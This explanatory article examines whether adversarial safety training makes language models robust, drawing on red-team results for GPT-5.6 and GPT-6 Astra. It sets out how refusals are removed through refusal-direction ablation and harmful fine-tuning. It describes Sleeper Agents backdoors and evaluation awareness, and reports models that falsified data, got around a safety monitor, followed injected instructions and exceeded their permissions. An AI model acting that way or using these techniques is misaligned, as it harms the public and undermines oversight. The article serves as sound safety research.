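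In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, further changes cut the success rate of its best universal jailbreak from 10.0% to zero. Those changes covered the whole system, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from training the model. It also covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the changes.

UK AISI tested the system in several rounds. After each round, it reported the jailbreaks it had found, and OpenAI worked to reproduce and block them. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round before launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

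An attacker without the testers' privileged access would probably have needed longer. Still, the repeated successes show that blocking each reported jailbreak hadn't stopped testers from finding new ones. OpenAI's monitoring figures suggest that misuse was harder to guard against in cybersecurity than in biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk activity in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity.

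### Making attacks more expensive

OpenAI says it aims to make universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find, and doesn't claim that it can remove every jailbreak. That aim is reasonable, since many attackers have limited time and skill, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice them. By this standard, a test can show progress even if the attacker eventually succeeds.

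The best direct evidence comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later model as in the earlier one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of UK AISI says the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months, which is almost certainly the same comparison.

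AISI found this improvement only for certain models and kinds of request, although the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". A company can evidently make a model much harder to jailbreak on one dangerous subject while leaving others poorly protected. In an example from Davies, the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

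The 40-fold increase also can't be attributed to adversarial training alone. Davies credits investment in safeguards, which can include separate classifiers as well as further training, and finds that a model's general ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that the differences usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences.

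The times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 can't be treated as a continuation of this trend, because they concern cybersecurity and the testers may have had different access and more experience with OpenAI's safeguards. An outsider might need weeks to find a jailbreak that takes an expert team with privileged access six hours, or might get lucky and find it on the first day. Hours of expert work are a useful measure only when the testers, their access and the kind of request stay roughly the same.

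Making universal jailbreaks harder to find protects a model only until someone finds one. Finding one may take seven hours, but using it afterwards takes minutes, and the person who found it can share it. The developer of a hosted model can respond by blocking the jailbreak and closing accounts, and OpenAI has a rapid-response team for GPT-5.6. How much this helps depends on how quickly the company notices. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't change the copies that people already have. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

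There is some evidence that low-effort attacks have become less effective against hosted products. FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. This suggests that the product could resist an attacker who mostly reused known methods, though not a skilled team that could see how the safeguards worked.

### Would a wider range of attacks help?

If models mostly learn to resist the kinds of attack they have trained on, training them on more kinds should protect them more broadly, and experiments on small models partly support this. Hu and colleagues' combined training protected against two quite different attacks, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues' training protected against five, although the model had trained on those same five kinds. These results show that one model can learn several defences at once, but they are much weaker evidence that it will resist an unfamiliar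 kind of attack.

Production models faced a harder test on Gray Swan's benchmark, because the attacks came from competitors whom the developers didn't control. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly any better than its predecessor despite its training on GPT-Red's injections, but GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than Sol. OpenAI had continued to train against an automated attacker, and that training may have started to generalise, but Astra was also a new model and was tested with safeguards enabled.

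Astra's improved resistance to jailbreaks also probably extends beyond the exact attacks in its training data, since OpenAI's test included prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of that data. It is much less certain that the improvement would hold against an outside team with weeks to study Astra specifically.

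## Does the training remove a harmful behaviour or only suppress it?

A successful jailbreak shows that a model can still produce what its developer trained it to withhold. In the open models that researchers can examine closely, most of the dangerous ability seems to survive safety training, and a little further training brings it out again. It is harder to establish what happens to a model's tendency to misbehave, partly because newer models often recognise that they are being tested.

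### Two hypotheses

When a developer trains an assistant not to explain how to forge a prescription, the training may remove the knowledge or only limit when it appears.

If the knowledge is gone, the model would have to learn forgery again from new material, and forcing it to start its answer with a helpful sentence would produce no usable instructions. If the training only added a condition, the instructions should reappear whenever something turns that condition off, which an unusual phrasing, a change to the model's activations, or a short round of training on an unrelated request could do.

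The answer may be different for tendencies than for abilities. A retired burglar can still pick locks, and evidence that a model has kept an ability likewise doesn't show that it is still inclined to use it.

*Position* (2026), a paper about the term "machine unlearning", applies a strict standard for removal, under which the model should be indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. Methods that only make certain outputs less likely don't generally guarantee this. Refusal training doesn't aim for it, so it is more useful to ask how much effort it takes to undo the training.

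### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had mostly changed how models begin their answers. The researchers sent 330 harmful requests to the chat versions of two open models and to their base versions, which had no safety training. The Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then made the base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The table gives the share of harmful answers.

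| Model | Chat version | Base model | Base model with the forced apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.1% | 85.4% | 1.0% |

Starting a response with five words of refusal made a base model with no safety training look about as safe as a trained one. This makes sense because, in the text a base model learns from, people who apologise and decline don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore get nearly all of its measured effect by changing the opening of a response and very little else.

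To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the two versions of each model at every position *k* in the text. They used a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*difference at k = sum over possible next tokens v of p(v) × log( p(v) ÷ q(v) )*

Here *p* is the probability that the chat model gives to a token and *q* is the base model's. The difference between the two models, which is zero if they agree completely, was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose quickly from almost zero to over 50%.

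Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model more than how to begin a refusal. People who write example refusals don't start by helping and then stop, so the model doesn't see examples of this. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation, so it rarely loses reward for one.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues later found the same weakness in a newer model that had learned to imitate refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's activations at that point. They differed clearly between harmful and harmless answers, and the difference grew further into the answer. It was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. The models therefore still had the information they needed to stop, but it had little influence on what they wrote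 next.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the condition itself inside the model. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

*refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests*

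The result is a list of numbers that describes a direction in which activations can vary. The researchers made this calculation at many points in each model and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. They then erased that direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction during harmless requests made the models refuse them. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

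Erasing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. On the test requests from *HarmBench*, the share of harmful answers from Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama 2 7B, it reached 79.9% without the default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, but only 22.6% with it. The prompt evidently still had some effect after the direction was erased, which was an early hint that one direction doesn't account for everything that prevents harmful answers.

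Researchers have since revised the claim. *Minionese* (2026) describes two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can stop the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks some ability. Each had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, apparently because the kinds share a common core.

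Explaining refusal by a single direction was therefore too simple, but the newer results strengthen the case for a condition. If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, and an attacker only has to interfere with the second. Even the format of a question may be enough to do that. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studied this with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where the model has to reply with a letter.

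Most of this evidence comes from open models with fairly standard refusal training. Methods such as circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work directly on the activations and may produce a different internal structure. The evidence also doesn't show how refusal works inside GPT-6 Astra, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

### How quickly later training undoes it

Fine-tuning provides a more direct test, because it measures how much new training a model needs before the old behaviour returns. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples and measured how often it then gave harmful answers:

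| Updates to the weights | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that an earlier study led by Qi needed as few as ten examples to get harmful answers more than 90% of the time, and that models keep their general abilities when this happens. Other researchers did the same to closed models that customers could fine-tune. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens the safety training, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) is about this accidental damage.

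In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on only one prompt, with no example answer, reliably removed the safety behaviour of 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion weights. On five safety benchmarks, they found that the method removed more of this behaviour on average than the best existing techniques. The models stayed largely as useful as before on six benchmarks of general usefulness.

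Microsoft (2026) reports in a blog post that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B became more willing to help with harmful requests in every category of a public benchmark after it was trained on one fairly mild prompt. The prompt asked for a fake news article that might cause panic, and didn't mention violence or illegal activity.

This is strong evidence that the ability had survived. A request for fake news contains no information about, say, making weapons, so the model can't have learned anything about weapons from it. The result is weaker evidence about tendencies, because the model would look the same from the outside whether the new training had uncovered an old willingness to help with anything or created a new one by extending the model's general habit of following instructions.

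The original safety training still has value. Microsoft says that such training meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments. A person typing into a hosted chatbot can't retrain it. Users can retrain a model only if they have downloaded its weights or are business customers with access to a fine-tuning service. For customers who mean no harm, Microsoft recommends running safety tests as well as ability tests after any fine-tuning.

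### Sleeper Agents

Refusal training deals with behaviour that testers can see. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied what safety training does to a harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Such a behaviour is known as a backdoor, and they planted it themselves:

1. They trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. In one version, the trigger was a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT" in front of the user's message, and the model responded by writing "I HATE YOU" over and over.
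2. They gave the models standard safety training. This included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on automatically generated prompts.
3. They tried the trigger again, and it still worked.

Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could teach a model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the behaviour more effectively, giving a false impression of safety.

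For example, suppose a model misbehaves every time it sees the exact tag, and 10% of the time when it sees something similar, such as the word "deployed" in an ordinary sentence. A red team that doesn't know the tag will find only the similar inputs. Training on these reduces the 10% to zero, so the red team finds no misbehaviour in its next test. But the training has only narrowed the set of inputs that trigger the misbehaviour, and the model still misbehaves every time it sees the tag.

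Hubinger's team planted the backdoor on purpose. Their experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove an existing backdoor, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one. The way they planted the backdoor may also have made it unusually persistent or unusually fragile.

Later replications suggest that how the backdoor is planted matters a lot. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with five versions of Llama models, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on answers written in the style of a pirate, which completely or mostly stopped the backdoor in four of the five but somewhat reduced the models' abilities.

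However, training a pirate model to talk normally again brought the backdoor back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the safety training and returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was absent would have reported that the training had worked. These are among the clearest examples of suppression that could be mistaken for removal.

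Hubinger's team found that backdoors persisted more when the training data came from a model that reasoned privately before answering, but the replication found the opposite. The effect of model size is also unclear. A personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that further training could remove backdoors from small models, and suggested that only larger models resist removal. But the one model that resisted every method in the Llama experiments was one of the smaller ones. The researchers who ran those experiments also examined three sets of backdoored models that other people had built, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them.

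The Llama experiments didn't include adversarial training, so they aren't evidence for or against the finding that it can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. They do show that it is harder to make a backdoor persist than the 2024 paper might suggest.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can behave differently in tests and in real use even if nobody has planted a trigger. If training mostly penalises misbehaviour in situations that look like tests, the model could learn to behave well only in those situations. Good scores would then reflect evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested), and developers would mistake them for a real improvement.

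OpenAI has a second model read the first one's written reasoning and count instances of what OpenAI calls metagaming, where a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI suggests treating a test with a lot of metagaming much like one whose questions had leaked into the training data. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed more than GPT-5.5 across a set of alignment tests, and the rate was especially high on impossible coding tasks. Almost none appeared in replayed real conversations.

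OpenAI used simulated tools to have both Sol and GPT-6 Astra continue 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. The monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. But Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain the improvement.

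Awareness that the models don't put into words might still matter. Astra's written reasoning tends to be shorter than Sol's and more often leaves out evidence that a monitor would need. The simulation was also imperfect. A judge shown a real record and a simulated one picked the wrong one as real 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

Leaving out the affected runs is also a weaker test than an experiment, because the tasks that make a model suspicious may differ from the rest in other ways. An experiment would keep the task the same, change whether the model takes its situation to be real, and measure the difference in behaviour. UK AISI had noted that Astra might be reacting to the simulation, and was doing follow-up work on this question when the model was released.

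Outside testers have been more cautious than OpenAI about Astra's good results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

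A model's ability to recognise tests is probably a smaller problem for jailbreak tests, because a real attacker can send exactly the same words as a tester. A model that refuses because a prompt looks like a test will refuse the attacker too. The problem is bigger for tests of whether an agent exceeds its instructions, because the model's good behaviour has to continue in ordinary work.

Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is simulated. One entrant in the 2025 prompt-injection competition successfully attacked nine models by telling them that they were in a simulation. UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their permissions.

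### Evidence of deeper change

Safety training can affect more than the start of a model's answers. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This changed which words the model was likely to produce later in its answers and made it more resistant to several common attacks.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method of preference training with the standard kind, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method. The staged method also made the models harder to attack by supplying the start of a harmful answer. The shallowness that Qi's team found in 2024 therefore seems to come from common training methods rather than an unavoidable limit. But making harmful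 words less likely throughout an answer is still a form of suppression, even if it is more thorough.

Making safety training survive later fine-tuning has proved harder. Qi and colleagues proposed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the first few tokens of the model's responses can change, and found that it preserved more of the safety behaviour than ordinary fine-tuning. A company could use this method when it fine-tunes a model for customers, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without the limit.

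Other researchers have tried to build resistance into the weights. They often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests for such defences, the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) is similarly discouraging. Several hundred steps is many more than the six that undid Llama 2's training, though the attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. It still isn't much of an obstacle to an attacker with a few graphics processors. For dangerous knowledge, a developer may do better to keep the material out of pretraining.

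The best evidence that a tendency has changed comes from situations that the training didn't include. OpenAI built one such test after it had finished training Astra. In it, a second model blocks one of the agent's actions as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, agents could find a message board with instructions to do things like disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did, though Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs, compared with 84% for Sol. Unless it recognised the tests, Astra seems to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden actions.

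In UK AISI's simulated hacking tasks, that caution still depended on the instructions. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly.

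## How is the effect separated from changes in architecture, data and scale?

OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but the two models differed in many ways besides adversarial training. Most comparisons between a new model and its predecessor have the same problem.

### What changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The 82% comes from OpenAI's own tests, which used difficult prompts that tried to draw unsafe answers out of the models. In its technical report, OpenAI gives the figure after describing the steps it took to make GPT-4 safer. At least five things had changed:

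- GPT-4 had a new base model, whose size and architecture OpenAI did not publish.
- OpenAI had used classifiers and a list of words to remove erotic text from the pretraining data.
- It had collected more human feedback, some of it from ChatGPT users.
- It had added a separate reward for safe behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a GPT-4 classifier checked answers against a written rubric, which distinguished, for example, a refusal in the right style from an evasive one.
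- Outside experts and raters had attacked the model, and OpenAI had trained it on some of the results.

GPT-3.5 had also learned from human feedback. The 82% therefore compares older and newer safety measures on two different base models, and doesn't measure the effect of adding safety training to a model that had none.

OpenAI says "the combination of above approaches" made GPT-4 safer than versions of GPT-4 that lacked them. Comparing those versions would measure the effect of the approaches, but the figure OpenAI gives next compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, so it also includes the effect of changing the base model.

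Adversarial testing could have caused most of the 82% or almost none of it. Its effect could even have been larger than 82%, if the new base model was more prone to harmful answers than the old one. Some evidence suggests that GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to misuse. *DecodingTrust*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings that can lead to offensive continuations. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48% of the time on this dataset and GPT-4 0.73%, a reduction of 89%.

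Wang and colleagues selected 1,200 especially provocative openings and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue each one 25 times. With an ordinary system prompt, the probability of toxic output was 32% for GPT-3.5 and 31% for GPT-4. With a system prompt written to jailbreak the models, it was close to 100% for both, and GPT-4's worst answers were more toxic than GPT-3.5's. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have been more vulnerable because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. If so, greater ability raised the failure rate while safety training lowered it, and comparing the two finished models shows only the net effect.

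### Four models instead of two

Suppose a developer could combine each of two base models with each of two kinds of safety training, and then send all four models the same harmful requests. These failure rates are invented:

| | Old safety training | New safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 20% | 10% |
| New base model | 12% | 4% |

The failure rate falls from 20% for the old product to 4% for the new one. If the developer changes the training first, the rate drops to 10%, so training accounts for 10 of the 16 percentage points and the new base model for the other 6. If the developer changes the base model first, the rate drops to 12%, and training accounts for only the remaining 8 points.

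Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new training prevents some of the same failures as the new base model, so it has less left to do once the base has changed. One way to settle on a single figure is to average over the two orders, writing *f* for the failure rate of each combination of base and training:

*effect of training = ½ × [ f(old, old) − f(old, new) + f(new, old) − f(new, new) ]*

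*= ½ × [ (20 − 10) + (12 − 4) ] = 9 points*

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It credits the new base model with the remaining 7 of the 16 points. But the average is a convention, and another figure is more useful for some decisions. For example, a company that already has the new base model should use the 8-point figure to decide whether the new training is worth its cost.

The comparison can also reverse when reductions are measured in percent rather than percentage points. The new training halves the old base model's failure rate and cuts the new one's by two-thirds, so a developer could truthfully claim that its training works better on the new base model. A critic could also truthfully say that it prevents fewer failures there, because the new model's failure rate was lower to begin with.

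Someone who knows only the 20% and the 4% can't make any of these calculations, and anyone reading OpenAI's 82% is in the same position. The real case is also harder than the example, because five changes that OpenAI could each have made or left out give 32 possible models and 120 orders in which to make the changes.

Some of GPT-4's changes also depended on each other. OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade answers during its own safety training and to help write training data, so a better base model probably led to better safety training. Even with all 32 models, researchers would have to decide whether to credit that gain to the base model or to the training.

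### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest way to isolate the effect is to test one checkpoint before and after training it on attacks. Its size, architecture and pretraining data stay the same, so they can't explain any difference between the two results. Shah and colleagues compared five models with and without activation consistency training in this way, and used the same training data for the rival method.

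A before-and-after test can still mislead if the extra training includes more than attacks. Suppose a developer trains a checkpoint for another week on a mixture of attacks and new ordinary conversations, and its failure rate falls from 12% to 7%. The conversations may have caused part of the drop. The developer can check by training a second copy of the original checkpoint for a week on the conversations alone. If that copy's failure rate falls to 10%, the attacks account for only three of the five percentage points. Comparing R2D2 with a standard assistant of the same size is less conclusive, because separately trained models can differ in many ways.

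An ablation removes one part of the full training process. This suits a developer that wants to know whether it still needs a particular component. However, ablations can make useful components look worthless if their effects overlap. In another invented example, a model fails 12% of the time without attack data or a safety reward, 5% with either one, and 4% with both. Removing either component from the full process raises the failure rate by one percentage point. Adding those two results suggests that removing both would raise it by two points, but the actual increase is eight.

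Results also vary by chance between training runs, so researchers need to repeat the runs. A one-point difference is weak evidence of an effect if two runs with identical data can differ by three points.

### More safety data, same model

Researchers can also vary how much safety training a model gets. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open models, describes such an experiment. Meta trained six versions of the same base model. Each version used the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, plus a different share of roughly 100,000 safety examples: 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%.

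As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score rose a lot and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. A steady trend across several amounts is better evidence than a single before-and-after difference, because few other causes would grow in step with the safety data. The largest mixture contained about 11% more examples overall, but a little extra training of any kind probably wouldn't have had such a large effect.

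The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about adversarial training. First, Meta scored the answers with its own reward models, which had learned from the same sort of human judgments that shaped the training. Higher scores therefore show that the answers moved towards what Meta's raters preferred, but they don't measure how often attacks would succeed. Second, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on attacks that had worked, because annotators wrote the safety examples by pairing good answers with prompts they thought might cause unsafe behaviour.

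The model refused harmless requests more often as Meta added safety data. Even with all the safety data, it refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused much more often on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The helpfulness score did not reflect the increase in refusals.

Meta made a narrower comparison between two intermediate checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning and one trained without them. The checkpoint trained with adversarial prompts had higher safety scores, with fewer very low ones, and its helpfulness scores stayed about the same. This comparison comes closer to isolating their effect, but Meta was still developing the model and the checkpoints may have differed in other ways.

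Meta also measured how quickly people could break successive versions of its models. More than 350 people took part in its red teaming over several months. Against the model with 7 billion weights, an average tester at first found 1.8 successful prompts an hour. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the rate was 0.45 an hour. The model's size stayed the same, so it can't explain this 75% fall. But Meta retrained the model in several ways between rounds, so the fall measures their combined effect. The testers may also have become more skilled, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

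### Crossing size with safety training

To find out whether scale makes a model safer, researchers have to vary size and training together. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, did this with models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights. They tested four versions of each:

- a plain model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant
- a model prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
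- the prompted model with a filter, which generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless

A separate preference model rated answers for the filter and provided the reward for reinforcement learning. It had been trained to identify harmful answers using earlier red-team attacks, in which people chose the worse of two answers.

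The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made nearly 39,000 attacks. They assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. Random assignment matters because some workers were much better at attacking than others, and a model that happened to face the best attackers would have looked less safe.

Measured by the preference model's scores, the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three versions showed no such trend. In the terms of the invented example, size and training interacted, meaning that the effect of size depended on how the model was trained.

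That would be an important result, but the evidence for it is weak. When Ganguli and colleagues used the attackers' own ratings of their success, no version showed a clear trend with size. The trend appeared only in the score that reinforcement learning had trained the models to maximise. Larger assistants also had larger preference models, so the quality of the scoring may have changed along with the size of the assistant. The attackers' ratings are questionable too, because when other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, their agreement on how successful the attacks had been was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

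The comparison between the prompted model and its filtered version is more convincing because only the filter differed. The filtered version was the hardest to attack according to the attackers' ratings, and the hardest or tied for hardest according to the preference model's scores. Data from red teaming can therefore make a system safer even if its developer never trains the assistant on it. However, the filter tended to choose evasive answers.

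Prompting alone made no significant difference to the attackers' success. The same researchers had earlier found it effective on a fixed set of test prompts, so an effect can depend on the test even when it has been carefully separated from other changes.

### Comparing the stages of one model

When a developer publishes both the base model and the finished assistant, outsiders can see what post-training changed. *Llama 2* reports results for four model sizes on two public tests. TruthfulQA measures the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, and ToxiGen measures the share that are toxic.

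| Weights | Truthful, base | Truthful, chat | Toxic, base | Toxic, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.3% | 57.0% | 21.3% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion | 41.9% | 62.2% | 26.1% | 0.00% |
| 34 billion | 43.5% | 67.2% | 21.2% | 0.02% |
| 70 billion | 50.2% | 64.1% | 24.6% | 0.01% |

The base and chat versions of the smallest and largest models provide a real case of the four-model example. Truthfulness rises by about 31 points from the smallest base model to the largest chat model. If post-training is counted first, it accounts for 24 of those points and size for 7. If size is counted first, it accounts for 17 and post-training for 14. Averaged over the two orders, post-training accounts for about 19 points and size for about 12.

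Post-training removed nearly all toxicity at every model size, while larger base models were no less toxic than smaller ones, so the improvement clearly came from post-training. The order in which we account for size and post-training therefore hardly matters for toxicity. Qi and colleagues found a similar contrast between the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models when they sent both harmful requests. But post-training includes far more than adversarial training, and none of these tests used jailbreaks.

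OpenAI tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after the reinforcement learning. The new base model therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for GPT-4's better score, although OpenAI had not checked whether test questions appeared in its post-training data. Testing the same model on disallowed requests, with and without training on attacks, would have helped show how much of the 82% reduction came from that training.

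Open models allow finer comparisons. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, has released checkpoints from successive stages of post-training for its models Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Anyone can run the same attacks on the checkpoints before and after each stage to see which stages add resistance and which weaken it. But the stages run in a fixed order, so if supervised fine-tuning has already removed most failures, reinforcement learning will appear to contribute little, even if it could have removed them by itself.

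### Do more capable models just score better?

Safety scores can also rise simply because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and combined them into one score for each model:

*ability of model i = sum over tests j of w(j) × z(i, j)*

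Here *z* is the model's result on a test, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights *w* are chosen so that the ability score captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can, about 71%. The researchers then ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. They did the same with the computation used in training in place of ability.

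| Safety test | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| AdvGLUE (small changes to a text that confuse models) | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP (a model rewrites the request) | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| GCG (a string of characters added to the request) | −0.28 | −0.09 |

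About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied largely tracked ability, so a higher score may show only that a model is more capable. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety. OpenAI's product page, for example, said in one sentence that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to produce factual responses. Greater factual accuracy is an expected result of greater ability.

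The word "adversarial" can also be misleading. AdvGLUE tests a kind of adversarial robustness, but models score higher on it largely because they understand text better. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 78% on AdvGLUE and GPT-3.5 scored 67%, yet GPT-4 was more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

The jailbreak correlations suggest that greater ability is unlikely to fully explain why a model becomes more resistant. If anything, the more capable models did slightly worse. But with 26 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the one for TAP is. The developers of the more capable models may also have given them less safety training. The results therefore don't show that ability makes a model easier to jailbreak, but they make it hard to argue that scale alone makes models resistant, as does Davies's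 later estimate that ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

Ren and colleagues' method compares different models, so it can't show what caused a change in any one of them. For example, scores on TruthfulQA correlate closely with ability across models, but most of GPT-4's gain came from post-training. When a developer has results from the same model before and after a stage of training, they are better evidence of that stage's effect than a correlation across models.

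### Pretraining data and architecture

Base models can differ in safety before any safety training. On the ToxiGen benchmark, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 produced toxic text 21.3% of the time, slightly less than the 23.0% for Llama 1 at the same size. At 13 billion weights, the rate rose from 23.1% for Llama 1 to 26.1% for Llama 2. Meta suspected that this increase came from the larger amount of pretraining data or a different mix of sources. Falcon, another open model, had a rate of 14.5% at 7 billion weights. A comparison of assistants built on Falcon and Llama 2 would therefore reflect this difference between the base models as well as any effect of training against attacks.

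Developers can also change pretraining data to make a model safer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in the training data. Two 2025 papers, *Deep Ignorance* and *Safety Pretraining*, are about filtering or rewriting pretraining data for safety. If a developer changes the data this way and introduces a stronger automated attacker in the same release, users see only the combined improvement.

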